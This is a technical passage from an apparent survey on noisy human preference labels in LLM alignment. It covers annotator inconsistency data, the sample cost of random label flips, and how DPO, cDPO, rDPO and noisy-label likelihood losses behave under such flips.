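Checking individual annotators is expensive when many pairs are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply the model of uninformative labels to a single annotator, who then agrees with an expert at a rate of

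(1 + c(1 − u))/2,

where c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2) and p_e is the probability that the expert prefers A. On clear pairs c = 1, and raising u from 0 to 0.2 lowers agreement from 100% to 90%. If every pair has a reward difference of 1 for both people, c is 0.21 and agreement falls only from 60.7% to 58.5%, which takes thousands of checks to detect reliably.

Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three real datasets with mostly close pairs, but far fewer on a fourth, where most preferences were clear. They recommend repeating comparisons instead. In their model, self-agreement is 1/2 + (1 − u)(1 − h)/2, where h is the chance that a careful person's repeat is no better than a coin flip. With u = 0.2 and h = 0, self-agreement is 90%, as in the running example.

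Repeats are more informative than expert labels only when h is small. If a careful person's answer to a close call is a fresh draw from the Bradley-Terry model each time, they will agree with themselves only 61% of the time at a reward difference of 1, even if they never guess. Then 1 − h equals 0.21, the same as c, and a repeat is no more informative than an expert's label. Unlike repeats, expert labels also expose people who consistently reverse their answers.

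### Inconsistency in real datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored language models' responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings for which the same person had given scores, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a person. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

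The PRISM median is not an error rate. It seems to come from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, while the overall count beside it is 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9%. Similar prompts can also have different responses, and someone who gives different scores to different responses has not contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model.

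The 44 exact repeats include contradictions such as one person scoring the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no real preference. But they selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases cannot show how common such answers are. The inconsistency rate also depends on the threshold. In a broader pool of similar prompts, counting only differences of at least two of a person's own standard deviations lowers the rate from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

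In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and people's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and there were only seven matched pairs in all. Less consistent annotators also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence of a directional bias. But guessing could contribute, since it pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, which lowers them wherever careful people score above 50.

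Repeated comparisons are closer to the data used for preference learning. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was only slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%). If 68% were equal to 1 − u/2, where u is the share of comparisons in which people guessed, they would have guessed 64% of the time, which is implausible. Many of the pairs were evidently close calls, and the scale included "about the same", so changing from a slight preference to a tie also counted as a change.

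Other tasks have produced more consistent judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. In *Play Favorites* (2025), trained annotators rated single responses, and a more expert team rated 210 of them separately. The annotators matched the experts 91% of the time on average, and at least 84% of the time on every quality rated. All three annotators of a response agreed 81% of the time, but raw agreement tends to be higher when most responses deserve the same rating.

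Liu and colleagues repeat an older figure, that more than 20% of preference labels in "many datasets" are noise, and cite four papers from 2023, by Zhao, Munos, Cui and Touvron with their respective colleagues. The figure therefore describes data from 2023 or earlier and is no guide to a dataset collected since. Its meaning also depends on whether "noise" refers to errors or to disagreement. If two people disagree on 20% of clear pairs, each has an error rate of about 11%. If each has an error rate of 20%, they disagree on 32%.

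### Disagreement as error or as a difference in values

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that disagreement shouldn't be treated as noise, because several answers can be valid within one society. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may think of Malaya's independence in 1957 and another of the formation of Malaysia in 1963. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. Training a reward model towards a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses.

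That count does not by itself show a difference in values. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgement had been random and independent with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more approved responses. A person can also accept two answers and still prefer one of them. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because Chua and colleagues found in them coherent local, practical or cultural grounds for the responses that a single-winner rule would drop.

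Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement is error depends on the task. It is error when people count the words in a document, but researchers should preserve it when people identify sexist language, because that task requires them to draw on their own beliefs. Kraus and Kroll stress that even then, some disagreement comes from inattention, unclear instructions and mistakes. They recommend practice rounds, short tasks and pilot studies to reduce these problems before interpreting the disagreement that remains.

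Forcing agreement can make the data worse. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who sought and achieved high agreement when classifying television programmes by violence. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

Repeating comparisons can separate unstable answers from stable ones, but a person who has misread the instruction may be as consistent as one with unusual values. Pairs with a known answer can help distinguish the two if values have no bearing on the answer, as with a correct and an incorrect sum. Someone who marks the worse answer by mistake should fail these, while someone with different values should pass. These pairs don't reveal every misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally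 supportive, and both can pass every consistency check. Detecting this difference requires asking annotators how they understood the question.

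## Work out how many comparisons are needed

Random errors at a measured flip rate ε multiply every win rate's distance from 50% by the signal factor s = 1 − 2ε. The number of labels needed to detect that distance grows with the inverse of its square, so errors multiply the number needed to tell which of two outputs is better by about 1/s². Estimating how much better it is can take far more labels.

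### Deciding one pair by majority vote

Suppose N people independently compare the same two outputs and the majority decides. If a faithful judgement favours the better output with probability p, its advantage over a coin flip is a = p − 1/2, and random errors reduce this advantage to sa. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, puts the probability that the better output fails to win a majority at no more than e^(−2Ns²a²). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

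N ≥ log(1/δ) / (2s²a²),

where log is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.7 and 95% confidence, the bound asks for 38 faithful labels. With ε = 0.2 the advantage falls from 0.20 to 0.12, and the bound asks for 105. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and an exact calculation gives about 15 and 45 labels, but the errors roughly triple the cost either way.

| Flip rate ε | Signal factor s | Price 1/s² | Labels to decide a pair with p = 0.7 | Faithful labels that 10,000 labels are worth |
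|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 59 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 105 | 3,600 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 150 | 2,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 937 | 400 |

The factor by which noise multiplies the number of comparisons needed rises steeply as ε approaches one half, and it also becomes more sensitive to errors in the estimate of ε. An estimate of 0.20 ± 0.04 puts the factor between 2.2 and 3.7, but an estimate of 0.40 ± 0.04 puts it between 13 and 69, which is too wide a range for planning a budget.

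### Why no method avoids the price

A cleverer rule than majority voting cannot escape the factor 1/s². Suppose someone knows that p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2 and only has to find out which output is better. Then A wins either 62% of recorded comparisons or 38%. The KL divergence between the two possibilities measures how much evidence one label provides, on average, for telling them apart. For win rates of 1/2 + μ and 1/2 − μ it is

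D = 2μ · log((1/2 + μ)/(1/2 − μ)),

or about 8μ² when μ is small. N independent labels provide N times as much evidence. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, any rule that picks A or B on the basis of N labels is wrong with probability at least (1/4)e^(−ND) in one of the two cases. An error probability of at most 5% therefore requires N ≥ log(5)/D. With faithful labels, μ = 0.2 and D = 0.34, so no rule can manage with fewer than 5. With the errors, μ = 0.12 and D = 0.117, and the minimum is 14. Since μ = sa, the evidence per label shrinks with s² when the advantage is small.

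This argument extends to rewards that depend on many features. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies how to minimize an unknown function of d variables using only comparisons. It constructs at least 2^(d/8) candidate functions with different minima. Identifying the right one takes evidence proportional to d, so the number of labels must grow with d/s².

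Collecting 1/s² times as many comparisons is also sufficient in some settings. For example, the corrected DPO loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues has a sample bound with the same 1/s² factor. In the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, a learner that corrects for the errors would in effect have s²n comparisons instead of n. For 10,000 comparisons, 100 features and s = 0.6, the square root in their bound rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

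### What the running example's labels are worth

On close pairs, the 10,000 labels of the running example are worth about 3,600 faithful ones. The calculation can also start from the counts:

worth = (faithful labels − reversed labels)² / all labels = (7,000 − 1,000)² / 10,000 = 3,600.

Coin flips enter only through the total, as scatter that the other labels have to overcome.

If the coin-flippers had skipped instead, the remaining 8,000 labels would be worth 6,000²/8,000 = 4,500, a quarter more than the full dataset. In general, if everyone who would have guessed skips, the worth rises by a factor of 1/(1 − u). Removing the 1,000 reversed labels instead would help more, since the remaining 9,000 would be worth about 5,400, but people who have misread the instruction have no reason to skip.

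A skip button does this only if the right people press it. If careful annotators also skip whenever their momentary impression of the difference is small, the remaining votes are more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For example, suppose each impression is the true reward difference plus logistic noise, which reproduces the Bradley-Terry model, and people skip when the impression is between −1 and 1. An output that is better by 1 then wins 81% of the recorded votes instead of 73%, and a learner that ignored the skips would infer a difference of 1.4. It is safer to offer "I did not read these" and "too close to call" as separate answers and to keep both in the data.

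### Estimating the size of a difference costs more

A reward model has to learn how far apart outputs are as well as their order. Fisher information measures how much one label contributes to such an estimate: with N labels, the variance of a good estimate is about 1 divided by N times the Fisher information. Chen and colleagues calculate it for comparisons without added flips. If Φ(z) is the advantage at a reward difference of z, and Φ′(z) is its slope, one comparison contributes

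Φ′(z)² / (1/4 − Φ(z)²).

In the Bradley-Terry model the slope is p(1 − p), and the expression simplifies to p(1 − p). Random flips multiply both Φ and Φ′ by s, which reduces the information to s²p²(1 − p)²/(q(1 − q)), where q = sp + ε is the recorded win rate. Dividing the information without flips by the information with them gives the price:

q(1 − q) / (s² p(1 − p)).

This ratio equals 1/s² at a tie and rises as the preference becomes clearer. For example, with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, q is 0.82 and the ratio is 0.1476/(0.64 × 0.09) = 2.56, compared with 1.56 at a tie.

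| Reward difference | Price at ε = 0.1 | Price at ε = 0.2 | Faithful labels that the running example's 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 11 | 920 |
| 5 | 22 | 68 | 150 |

Labelling errors raise the number of comparisons needed to measure a large difference, because a learner judges its size from rare upsets. In the running example, errors cause most of the apparent upsets at a difference of 3 or 5. Estimating a difference of 3 to within ±0.5, with 95% confidence, takes about 340 faithful labels or 3,700 from the running example. These figures assume that the learner knows ε. If it has to estimate ε from the same labels, it needs even more.

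Noise also affects which pairs to collect. A faithful label carries 0.25 units of information about the size of the difference when the preference probability p is 0.5, and 0.09 when p is 0.9. Close pairs are therefore better for estimating the size of a difference, and noise widens that advantage, even though it takes many labels to decide which item in a close pair is preferred.

### Why clear preferences can survive heavy noise

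When one output is clearly better than the other, a few noisy labels are still enough to order them. In the running example, an output that is better by 5 wins 80% of recorded comparisons, so a majority of seven labels picks it with 96% probability. A system that only needs the order may therefore do well at noise rates that would ruin its estimates of how much better one output is.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this kind for DPO and related losses. They measure how often a trained model ranks a new pair wrongly, regardless of how large the mistake is. In their setting, each prompt calls for one of two single-token answers, and the model represents the prompt as a unit vector with d entries. These vectors cluster around two directions, one for each answer. Each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution,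 which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere.

Early in training, the model's boundary between the two groups depends on the difference between their average vectors. Random flips shrink this difference to s times its original length but do not change its direction on average. Chance variation in the sample can still tilt the boundary, and the number of comparisons needed to keep the tilt small grows as 1/s², up to logarithmic factors. If the groups are far apart, a slight tilt misclassifies almost no prompts, so accuracy hardly falls until the noise is severe.

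The theorem has several conditions. Let n be the number of comparisons, 2φ the angle between the two central directions, and k the concentration of each cluster, scaled by the dimension. Let θ be a small limit on how far the boundary may turn during training.

- There are at least 25 comparisons and 64 dimensions.
- The separation satisfies tan φ ≤ √(log n), and b = k/(5(k + 2)) − cos φ − 2√θ is positive.
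- Training stops early, after a time of at most sin(θ)/(4β²D) divided by the learning rate, where D limits the curvature of the loss.
- The flip rate satisfies ε ≤ 1/2 − (16/b² + 3/2) · ((2 + k)/k) · √(log(n)/n).

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n − 8/(n²d²), the model misranks at most a fraction c·exp(−dk²/(5(2 + k))) of new pairs, for some constant c. That fraction is practically zero when the model has thousands of dimensions and the clusters are concentrated.

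These conditions require n, the number of comparisons, to be more than 20 billion. Since k/(5(k + 2)) is always below 0.2, cos φ must be too, so the two central directions must be more than 156 degrees apart. This makes tan φ greater than 4.89, and √(log n) must therefore also exceed 4.89. No preference dataset is close to that size, so the theorem explains a mechanism but can't guarantee the outcome of a real training run.

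The experiments are better evidence for practice. Im and Li fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on statements expressing particular attitudes, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to a higher noise rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average vectors of the two groups were 18.3 apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. The vectors had a length of about 140. If both figures use the same scale, even the better-separated groups were only about 8 degrees apart, so the better-separated groups tolerated more noise even far outside the theorem's conditions.

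Separation depends on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both sets of statements more widely and tolerated more noise, while a model with 3 billion parameters separated them less and tolerated less noise. Someone planning a dataset can use a small set of trusted labels to compute these distances before training.

### Answers that fade into coin flips near ties

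The calculations so far take the advantage a as given, but it shrinks as two outputs approach each other in quality. Jamieson and colleagues describe this with a comparison oracle, an abstract source of answers about which of two points x and y has the lower value of a function f. For preference learning, f can be the reward with its sign changed. The oracle is correct with probability at least

1/2 + min(δ₀, μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)),

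where μ is a positive constant, δ₀ is a ceiling of at most 1/2, and κ ≥ 1 determines how quickly the answers fade near a tie. With κ = 1 the advantage never falls below a fixed level, as in the bounded-error model. With κ above 1 it vanishes at a tie.

For bowl-shaped functions whose curvature stays between two positive constants, the error in f after T comparisons in d dimensions has a proven lower limit. This limit falls exponentially with T/d when κ = 1 and is proportional to (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) when κ > 1.

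| κ | Advantage near a tie is proportional to | Smallest achievable error, up to constants | Cost of reducing the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | e^(−cT/d) | a fixed number of extra comparisons |
| 1.5 | the square root of the gap | d/T | 10 times as many |
| 2 | the gap | √(d/T) | 100 times as many |
| 3 | the square of the gap | (d/T)^(1/4) | 10,000 times as many |

The paper's algorithm, which adjusts one coordinate at a time and does not require κ as an input, comes close. For κ above 1, its error shrinks with T at the optimal rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but is up to d times larger. For κ = 1, its error falls exponentially with √(T/d) instead of T/d.

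The Bradley-Terry model has κ = 2. Near a tie, the probability of preferring the better option exceeds one half by about a quarter of the reward difference z. This excess, σ(z) − 1/2, is at least 0.23z for differences up to 1 and at least 0.23 beyond, so the oracle's condition holds with μ = δ₀ = 0.23. Dividing the reward difference by ten therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by about a hundred. By Hoeffding's bound, deciding a pair with 95% confidence takes 29 faithful labels at a difference of 1, about 2,400 at 0.1 and 240,000 at 0.01. The running example's errors multiply each number by 2.8. A wrong choice also loses less reward as the difference shrinks, so for most purposes it makes sense to stop well before the closest pairs are settled.

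Other faults change μ. Random flips replace μ by sμ, and since the limit for κ = 2 depends on μ²T, they again multiply the number of comparisons needed by 1/s². For the hurried annotator, whose reward differences are divided by τ, μ is τ times smaller, so the number needed near ties grows by a factor of τ². With τ = 2 this factor is 4, the same as for a flip rate of 0.25.

Asking for scores instead of comparisons would not improve the rate. Jamieson and colleagues show that even for this well-behaved class of functions, scores with random noise cannot reduce the error faster than 1/√T. When the noise is Gaussian, comparing two scores gives an oracle with κ = 2.

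### When repetition stops helping

If every answer has at least a fixed advantage over chance, repeating each comparison can make the result almost error-free. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) notes that the number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of that advantage. If a person would always pick the better output but their labels flip at rate ε, the advantage is s/2, so the number of repetitions per comparison is proportional to 1/s².

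After this preparation, methods for exact comparisons apply. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) gives one for convex functions whose slope changes gradually. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons grows with d/√r, where r is the target error relative to the initial scale of the problem. Reducing the error to a hundredth therefore takes about ten times as many comparisons. The paper shows that majority votes preserve this rate when each answer is correct with at least a known probability p above one half. An earlier bound for such answers, cited in the paper, grows with d/(r(p − 1/2)²), so the same reduction would require a hundred times as many comparisons.

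None of this carries over to Bradley-Terry answers, because no fixed number of repetitions is enough for every pair. Scheinberg and Xiong do not study answers whose reliability depends on the gap. Chen and colleagues show how this dependence changes the number of comparisons a learner needs to find the direction in which a function improves. With exact or bounded-error answers, reaching accuracy r takes a number of comparisons that grows with d·log(d/r). When answers become less reliable near ties, Chen and colleagues estimate the slope multiplied by Φ′(0), the rate at which the advantage grows with the gap. This takes about d²/r⁴ comparisons, or d²/r³ if the function's curvature also changes gradually. They prove that no method can improve on these powers of d and r.

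The fourth power comes from a tradeoff in choosing the distance between the compared points. To measure the slope at a point, the learner compares that point with another at distance h. If h is small, the two are nearly tied and the answers are close to coin flips, so the variance of the estimate is proportional to d²/(h²T). If h is large, the slope changes along the way and biases the estimate by an amount proportional to h. Accuracy r therefore requires h of about r and T of about d²/r⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons. Random flips multiply Φ′(0) by s, and substituting this into the bounds shows that a given accuracy in the slope itself takes 1/s² times as many comparisons in both cases.

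A linear reward avoids the conflict because its slope is the same everywhere and the learner can compare outputs that lie far apart. Under the guarantees for linear rewards, halving the error therefore takes only about four times as many comparisons, but these guarantees depend on the features being right.

Repetition can also waste labels if the learner keeps only the majority verdict. Near a tie, a majority of three has 1.5 times the advantage of a single label, so it is as informative as 1.5² = 2.25 labels but requires three. With many votes per pair, the verdict retains only 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the votes. It also leaves out how one-sided the votes were, which is the evidence about the size of the difference. Recording every vote avoids both losses. If the budget is fixed and the reward model can generalise across pairs, new pairs are usually more useful than repeats, because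 they provide the same kind of evidence and also improve coverage.

More votes also do nothing about errors that the voters share or that an adversary has chosen.

### How the price compares with experiments

The factor 1/s² applies to the number of labels, but developers care about how good the trained model is. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) was an early controlled test of how the two are connected. It used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model, tiny by today's standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer in dialogues. It took correct labels from a larger reward model, corrupted them, and used the same reward model to judge how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before DPO.

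The small losses below 30% noise and the steep ones above 40% fit the way a label's worth falls as noise rises. Going from 20% to 30% noise divides that worth by 2.25, going from 30% to 40% divides it by 4, and going from 40% to 45% divides it by 4 again. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of its contests. This is plausible because 100,000 labels with that noise rate are worth 1,000 correct ones. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below one half, so training on them did harm. A stronger KL penalty and more dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, generally didn't help.

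The experiment also compared random flips with errors concentrated near ties and found no significant difference at the same overall noise rate. This is surprising if errors near ties matter less, but most of the pairs may have been close. Labels drawn from the plain Bradley-Terry model would have disagreed with the reward model on more than 20% of the summary pairs and nearly 30% of the dialogue pairs. The study counts these disagreements as noise, even though they faithfully reflect split preferences.

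Later work with larger models measures how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The gain in reward over an average answer was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

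They repeated the experiment for the two smaller models with Bradley-Terry labels, 33.6% of which favoured the answer with the lower reward. The same curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, compared with 97% to 99% for noiseless labels. For the smallest model, log M fitted the noisy results equally well. All of these labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of random flips.

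If flips do act like a smaller M, moderate noise reduces reward only slightly because √(log M) grows so slowly. At a flip rate of 0.2, 300,000 labels are equivalent to 108,000 noise-free ones, and √(log M) falls by only 4%. At a flip rate of 0.45, they are equivalent to 3,000, and √(log M) falls by 20%. For the same reason, large improvements require far more comparisons. Doubling √(log M) from a start of 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

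This slow growth is compatible with a suboptimality gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The gap measures the distance to a fixed best policy, while the gain in this experiment comes from finding exceptional answers among ever more candidates, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove a ceiling on that gain in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ ς · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2vM))),

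where ς is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, and v is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a K of about 8. At that budget, the ceiling stops rising once vM reaches about 1,500, and further comparisons can raise it only if the policy may also move further from the reference model.

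## Choose a training loss for labels flipped at random

If every pair's label is flipped at random with the same measured probability ε, the next step is to choose the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. A loss can ignore the errors, soften the labels, model the errors, or subtract their average effect. These options usually give the same ranking of two outputs, but they produce reward differences of different sizes and behave differently when labels are scarce.

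### Five losses and what they converge to

For one comparison, let z be the reward of the output marked as better minus the reward of the other output, according to the current model. For a separate reward model, z is r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), and for DPO it is the expression inside σ in the loss given earlier. The ordinary DPO loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and reversing the label changes it to ℓ(−z).

In the example pair, 90% of faithful judgements favour A, so the true reward difference is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With ε = 0.2, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of recorded comparisons. The last column shows the reward difference that each loss approaches as labels on this pair accumulate.

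| Loss | Formula for one label | Learned difference (true value 2.20) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | ℓ(z) | 1.05 |
| cDPO | (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) | 0.59 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | −log((1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)) | 2.20 |
| rDPO | ((1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε) | 2.20 |
| Sigmoid loss (symmetric) | σ(−z) | grows without limit |

DPO fits the recorded win rate. Its average loss is 0.74ℓ(z) + 0.26ℓ(−z), which is lowest at z = log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

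Conservative DPO (cDPO; Mitchell, 2023) uses label smoothing, which counts each label as 80% for the recorded winner and 20% for the loser. A's share becomes 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 64.4%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.59. The recorded labels already contain the flips, so smoothing adds the same amount of noise a second time.

The noisy-label likelihood uses the model to predict the recorded label instead of the faithful one. With a 20% flip rate, the predicted probability of the recorded label is 0.8σ(z) + 0.2σ(−z), which equals 74% when σ(z) = 0.9. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, note that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on the noisy-label loss. The two losses have their minima in different places. Xu and colleagues use the same likelihood but give each pair its own flip rate.

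Robust DPO (rDPO), the corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. On this pair it averages 0.9ℓ(z) + 0.1ℓ(−z), the same as DPO on faithful labels. The sigmoid loss averages 0.74 − 0.48σ(z), which keeps falling as z grows, so minimizing it shows which output is better but not by how much.

All five losses train the policy to prefer A, but DPO and cDPO make that preference too weak. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability, the trained policy would choose A over B 90% of the time under rDPO, 74% under DPO and 64% under cDPO.

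Near a tie, DPO shrinks every difference by the signal factor s = 1 − 2ε, and cDPO shrinks it by s². DPO's shrinkage has the same effect on the policy as raising β to β/s, so a developer who tunes β based on results may undo much of it without knowing the labels contain errors.

### When shrinkage reverses a preference

If most faithful votes favor one response, most votes will still favor it after random flips, so a model that could fit every pair separately would keep the right order. Real models fit all pairs using shared features and must also rank pairs that nobody compared. Because flips shrink some score differences more than others, combining those differences can produce the wrong order.

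Suppose the reward is 5 per unit of accuracy plus 1 per unit of clarity. Half the pairs differ only by one unit of accuracy, and the other half only by one unit of clarity. At ε = 0.2, DPO with unlimited data learns a weight of 1.36 for accuracy and 0.57 for clarity. The accuracy weight shrinks to 27% of its true value, but the clarity weight only to 57%.

Now suppose A is one unit more accurate than B, and B is three units clearer. A is better by 5 − 3 = 2, but DPO learns a difference of 1.36 − 3 × 0.57 = −0.35, which favours B. cDPO also favours B, with weights of 0.74 and 0.34, while rDPO and the noisy-label likelihood recover the true weights, 5 and 1. DPO's wrong weights fit every recorded win rate exactly, so held-out comparisons of the same two kinds would not reveal the error.

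The outputs keep their order if all the weights shrink by the same factor. This happens when all reward differences in the data are small, or when the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The outputs also keep their order when people compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each output its own reward, because the fitted rewards then rank the outputs by their total wins.

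Another option is to train with ordinary DPO and correct the result. If 20% of labels are flipped, a learned difference of 1.05 corresponds to a recorded win rate of 74%, a win rate of 90% without the flips, and a true difference of 2.20. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proposes correcting a policy that DPO has trained on noisy labels, and also derives an unbiased loss. But converting each difference separately never changes its sign, so it would leave B ahead in the accuracy example.

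### Why rDPO is unbiased, and what that guarantees

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues adapted rDPO from a 2013 method by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues for classification with noisy labels. The correction is unbiased in the sense that its average over random flips equals the loss on the faithful label. To prove this, let z be the difference in favour of the output that the person faithfully preferred. The label is intact with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the average loss is

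(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) + ε · [(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z)] / (1 − 2ε).

The two terms in ℓ(−z) cancel, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²)ℓ(z) / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, this equals ℓ(z). The proof holds for any ℓ, so the same correction works for training a reward model and for other losses.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues then bound the error of the policy that minimises the average rDPO loss. For the simplest version they assume that:

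- faithful labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each label flips independently at a known rate ε below one half;
- the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of an answer is θ·φ, up to normalisation, where φ is a bounded list of d features;
- the parameters θ have length at most B and sum to zero, which rules out different parameters that describe the same policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned parameters θ̂ then satisfy

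‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) + C′B√λ.

Here θ* is the parameter vector of the target policy, which maximises latent reward minus the KL penalty, and C and C′ are unspecified constants. The square of the error on the left is the average squared error, over the data, in the score differences θ·(φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)), plus λ times the squared length of θ̂ − θ*. The number λ can be zero if the feature differences in the data vary along every direction. As before, γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of rewards.

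A second theorem turns this into a bound on the suboptimality gap. It assumes that no reward exceeds r_max and that answers from the reference model vary along every feature direction. The gap is then at most r_max · √(κ/2) times the parameter error, where κ is the coverage measure introduced earlier. Apart from constants and logarithms, this gives

gap ≲ √κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n) + √κ · (d/n)^(1/4).

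The second term comes from the λ that the theorem requires. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues drop it when the sampled feature differences vary along every direction. Strictly, the sample must also be large enough to resemble the population. The first term then stays the same if n grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same increase in data derived earlier for random flips.

The bound is far too loose to predict results for a language model. With β = 0.1, γ is about 0.10 if no score θ·φ exceeds 5 in absolute value, but only about two billionths if scores may reach 50. When all of a neural network's parameters are trained, the bound also contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, so it does not guarantee that the error vanishes.

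### The objection to the noisy-label likelihood

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject the noisy-label likelihood as biased because its average value differs from the DPO loss on faithful labels, and because the log-odds of a recorded label differ from those of a faithful one. Both observations are correct. On the example pair, the average loss at the true difference is 0.573 for the noisy-label likelihood and 0.325 for DPO on faithful labels, and the log-odds are 1.05 for a recorded label and 2.20 for a faithful one.

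The learned reward can still be correct despite both observations, because training depends only on where the loss is lowest. The noisy-label likelihood loss is lowest where the predicted rate ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) equals the recorded rate q, which happens only at σ(z) = p. The estimate therefore converges to the true difference as data accumulate, provided that ε is right, the model can represent the true reward and the data cover the relevant differences. rDPO depends on the same conditions.

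When labels are limited, the noisy-label likelihood can work much better than rDPO. Suppose the reward has one unknown weight, the true reward difference is 1 for half the pairs and 5 for the other half, and ε = 0.2. In large samples, rDPO then needs about 5.7 times as many labels as the noisy-label likelihood to estimate the weight with the same precision. On the pairs with a difference of 5, nearly every vote for the worse output is a flip. The noisy-label likelihood gives these votes little influence, whereas rDPO counts them heavily and relies on the other labels to cancel them.

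rDPO has an advantage in optimisation. Its loss is convex in z, so for a log-linear policy any minimum that training finds is the lowest one. The noisy-label likelihood flattens out at both ends and can have several local minima, which makes the result depend more on where training starts.

### How rDPO goes wrong

Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, two of the losses have a simpler form:

- cDPO: ℓ(z) + εz
- rDPO: ℓ(z) − (ε/(1 − 2ε))z

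cDPO therefore adds a penalty on large differences to the DPO loss, and rDPO adds a reward for them. For a pair with a single label, ℓ(z) approaches zero as z grows, while rDPO's extra term falls without limit. At ε = 0.2 the rDPO loss is about −3.3 at z = 10 and −33 at z = 100. No finite reward difference minimises it, even if the label is one of the flipped ones.

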